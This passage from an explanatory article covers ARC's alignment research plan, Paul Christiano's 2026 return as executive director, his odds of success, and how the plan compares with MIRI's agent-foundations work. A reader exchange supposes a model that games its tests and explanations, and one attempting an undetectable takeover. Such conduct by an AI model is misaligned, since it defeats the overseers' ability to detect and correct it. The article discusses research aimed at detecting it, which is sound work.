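This plan also reflects Christiano's earlier demand for a low alignment tax. ARC conjectures that finding the explanation takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. If the two take equally long, the tax is 100%, which ARC considers a small burden for avoiding a catastrophe. At the growth rate assumed earlier for developers' compute, doubling the compute required means a delay of about five months. But the constant could be fifty, and Christiano had called even a tenfold slowdown almost hopeless. He says he is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training.

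### Christiano's return

For part of this period, Christiano was technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute and then at its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he is still an adviser. In 2026 he returned to ARC as executive director. He also joined the board and the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI. As a government adviser, he takes no part in matters that concern OpenAI or in evaluations of any company's models.

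*Returning to ARC* gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Christiano sees ARC's plan as the most promising backup. The plan depends on two claims. He thinks the first, that everything a computer does has a good explanation, is very likely true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than it was to find the behaviour. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

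These odds are much lower than the 50% he once gave for solving the worst-case problem in the 2021 report, but the new estimate has a deadline and includes making the method work on real models.

One commenter asked why a model that games its tests wouldn't learn to game the explanation too. Christiano replied that two models can behave identically in training through different reasoning, and that a loss based on explanations can penalise the difference. If a model were attempting a takeover, the estimator would give a higher probability that a thorough investigation of some incident would find something horribly wrong. It would never report that the model is "trying" to take over. He concedes that this misses a takeover that no investigation would uncover. To detect one, developers would need to refer to the diamond itself instead of pictures of it. He started with that problem in 2021 and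 says he has only part of an answer.

### How close this is to agent foundations

ARC is now working on logical uncertainty, a problem from MIRI's 2014 agenda. In 2018, work on this problem had looked like procrastination to Christiano. An estimator has to predict what a network will do from its parameters, without running it, much as one would predict what Soares and Fallenstein's machine will do from its blueprint. Christiano now also thinks that the large majority of alignment work should aim at scientific understanding, which he thinks he underrated in 2016.

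This is partly a return to understanding first, but ARC wants to understand something quite different. MIRI studied ideal agents, whereas ARC wants a theory that explains whatever network gradient descent finds, however ugly. The theory doesn't mention agents, goals or utility functions. It would not depend on good reasoning having a short description, because ARC allows an explanation to be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use the explanation, and developers would see only the algorithm's estimates. The theory would therefore not let people recognise their own thinking in an idealised version of the AI's, which Taylor had hoped to do.

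ARC can also fail sooner and more clearly, because its methods have to outperform sampling on a fixed compute budget, and anyone can check whether they do. "Logical Induction" did not have to outperform any particular rival method. MIRI's search for an alternative to gradient descent had no such test either, and MIRI took about three years to conclude that the search had largely failed.

Soares's main objection to the 2021 report still applies, because an explanation built up during training would not cover abilities that an AI gains outside gradient descent. One reader of Christiano's announcement asked a similar question about systems that keep learning after deployment. Christiano also accepts that if an aligned AI builds another AI, ARC's methods don't guarantee that the new one is aligned. The first AI would have to solve that problem itself, with whatever techniques ARC could give it.
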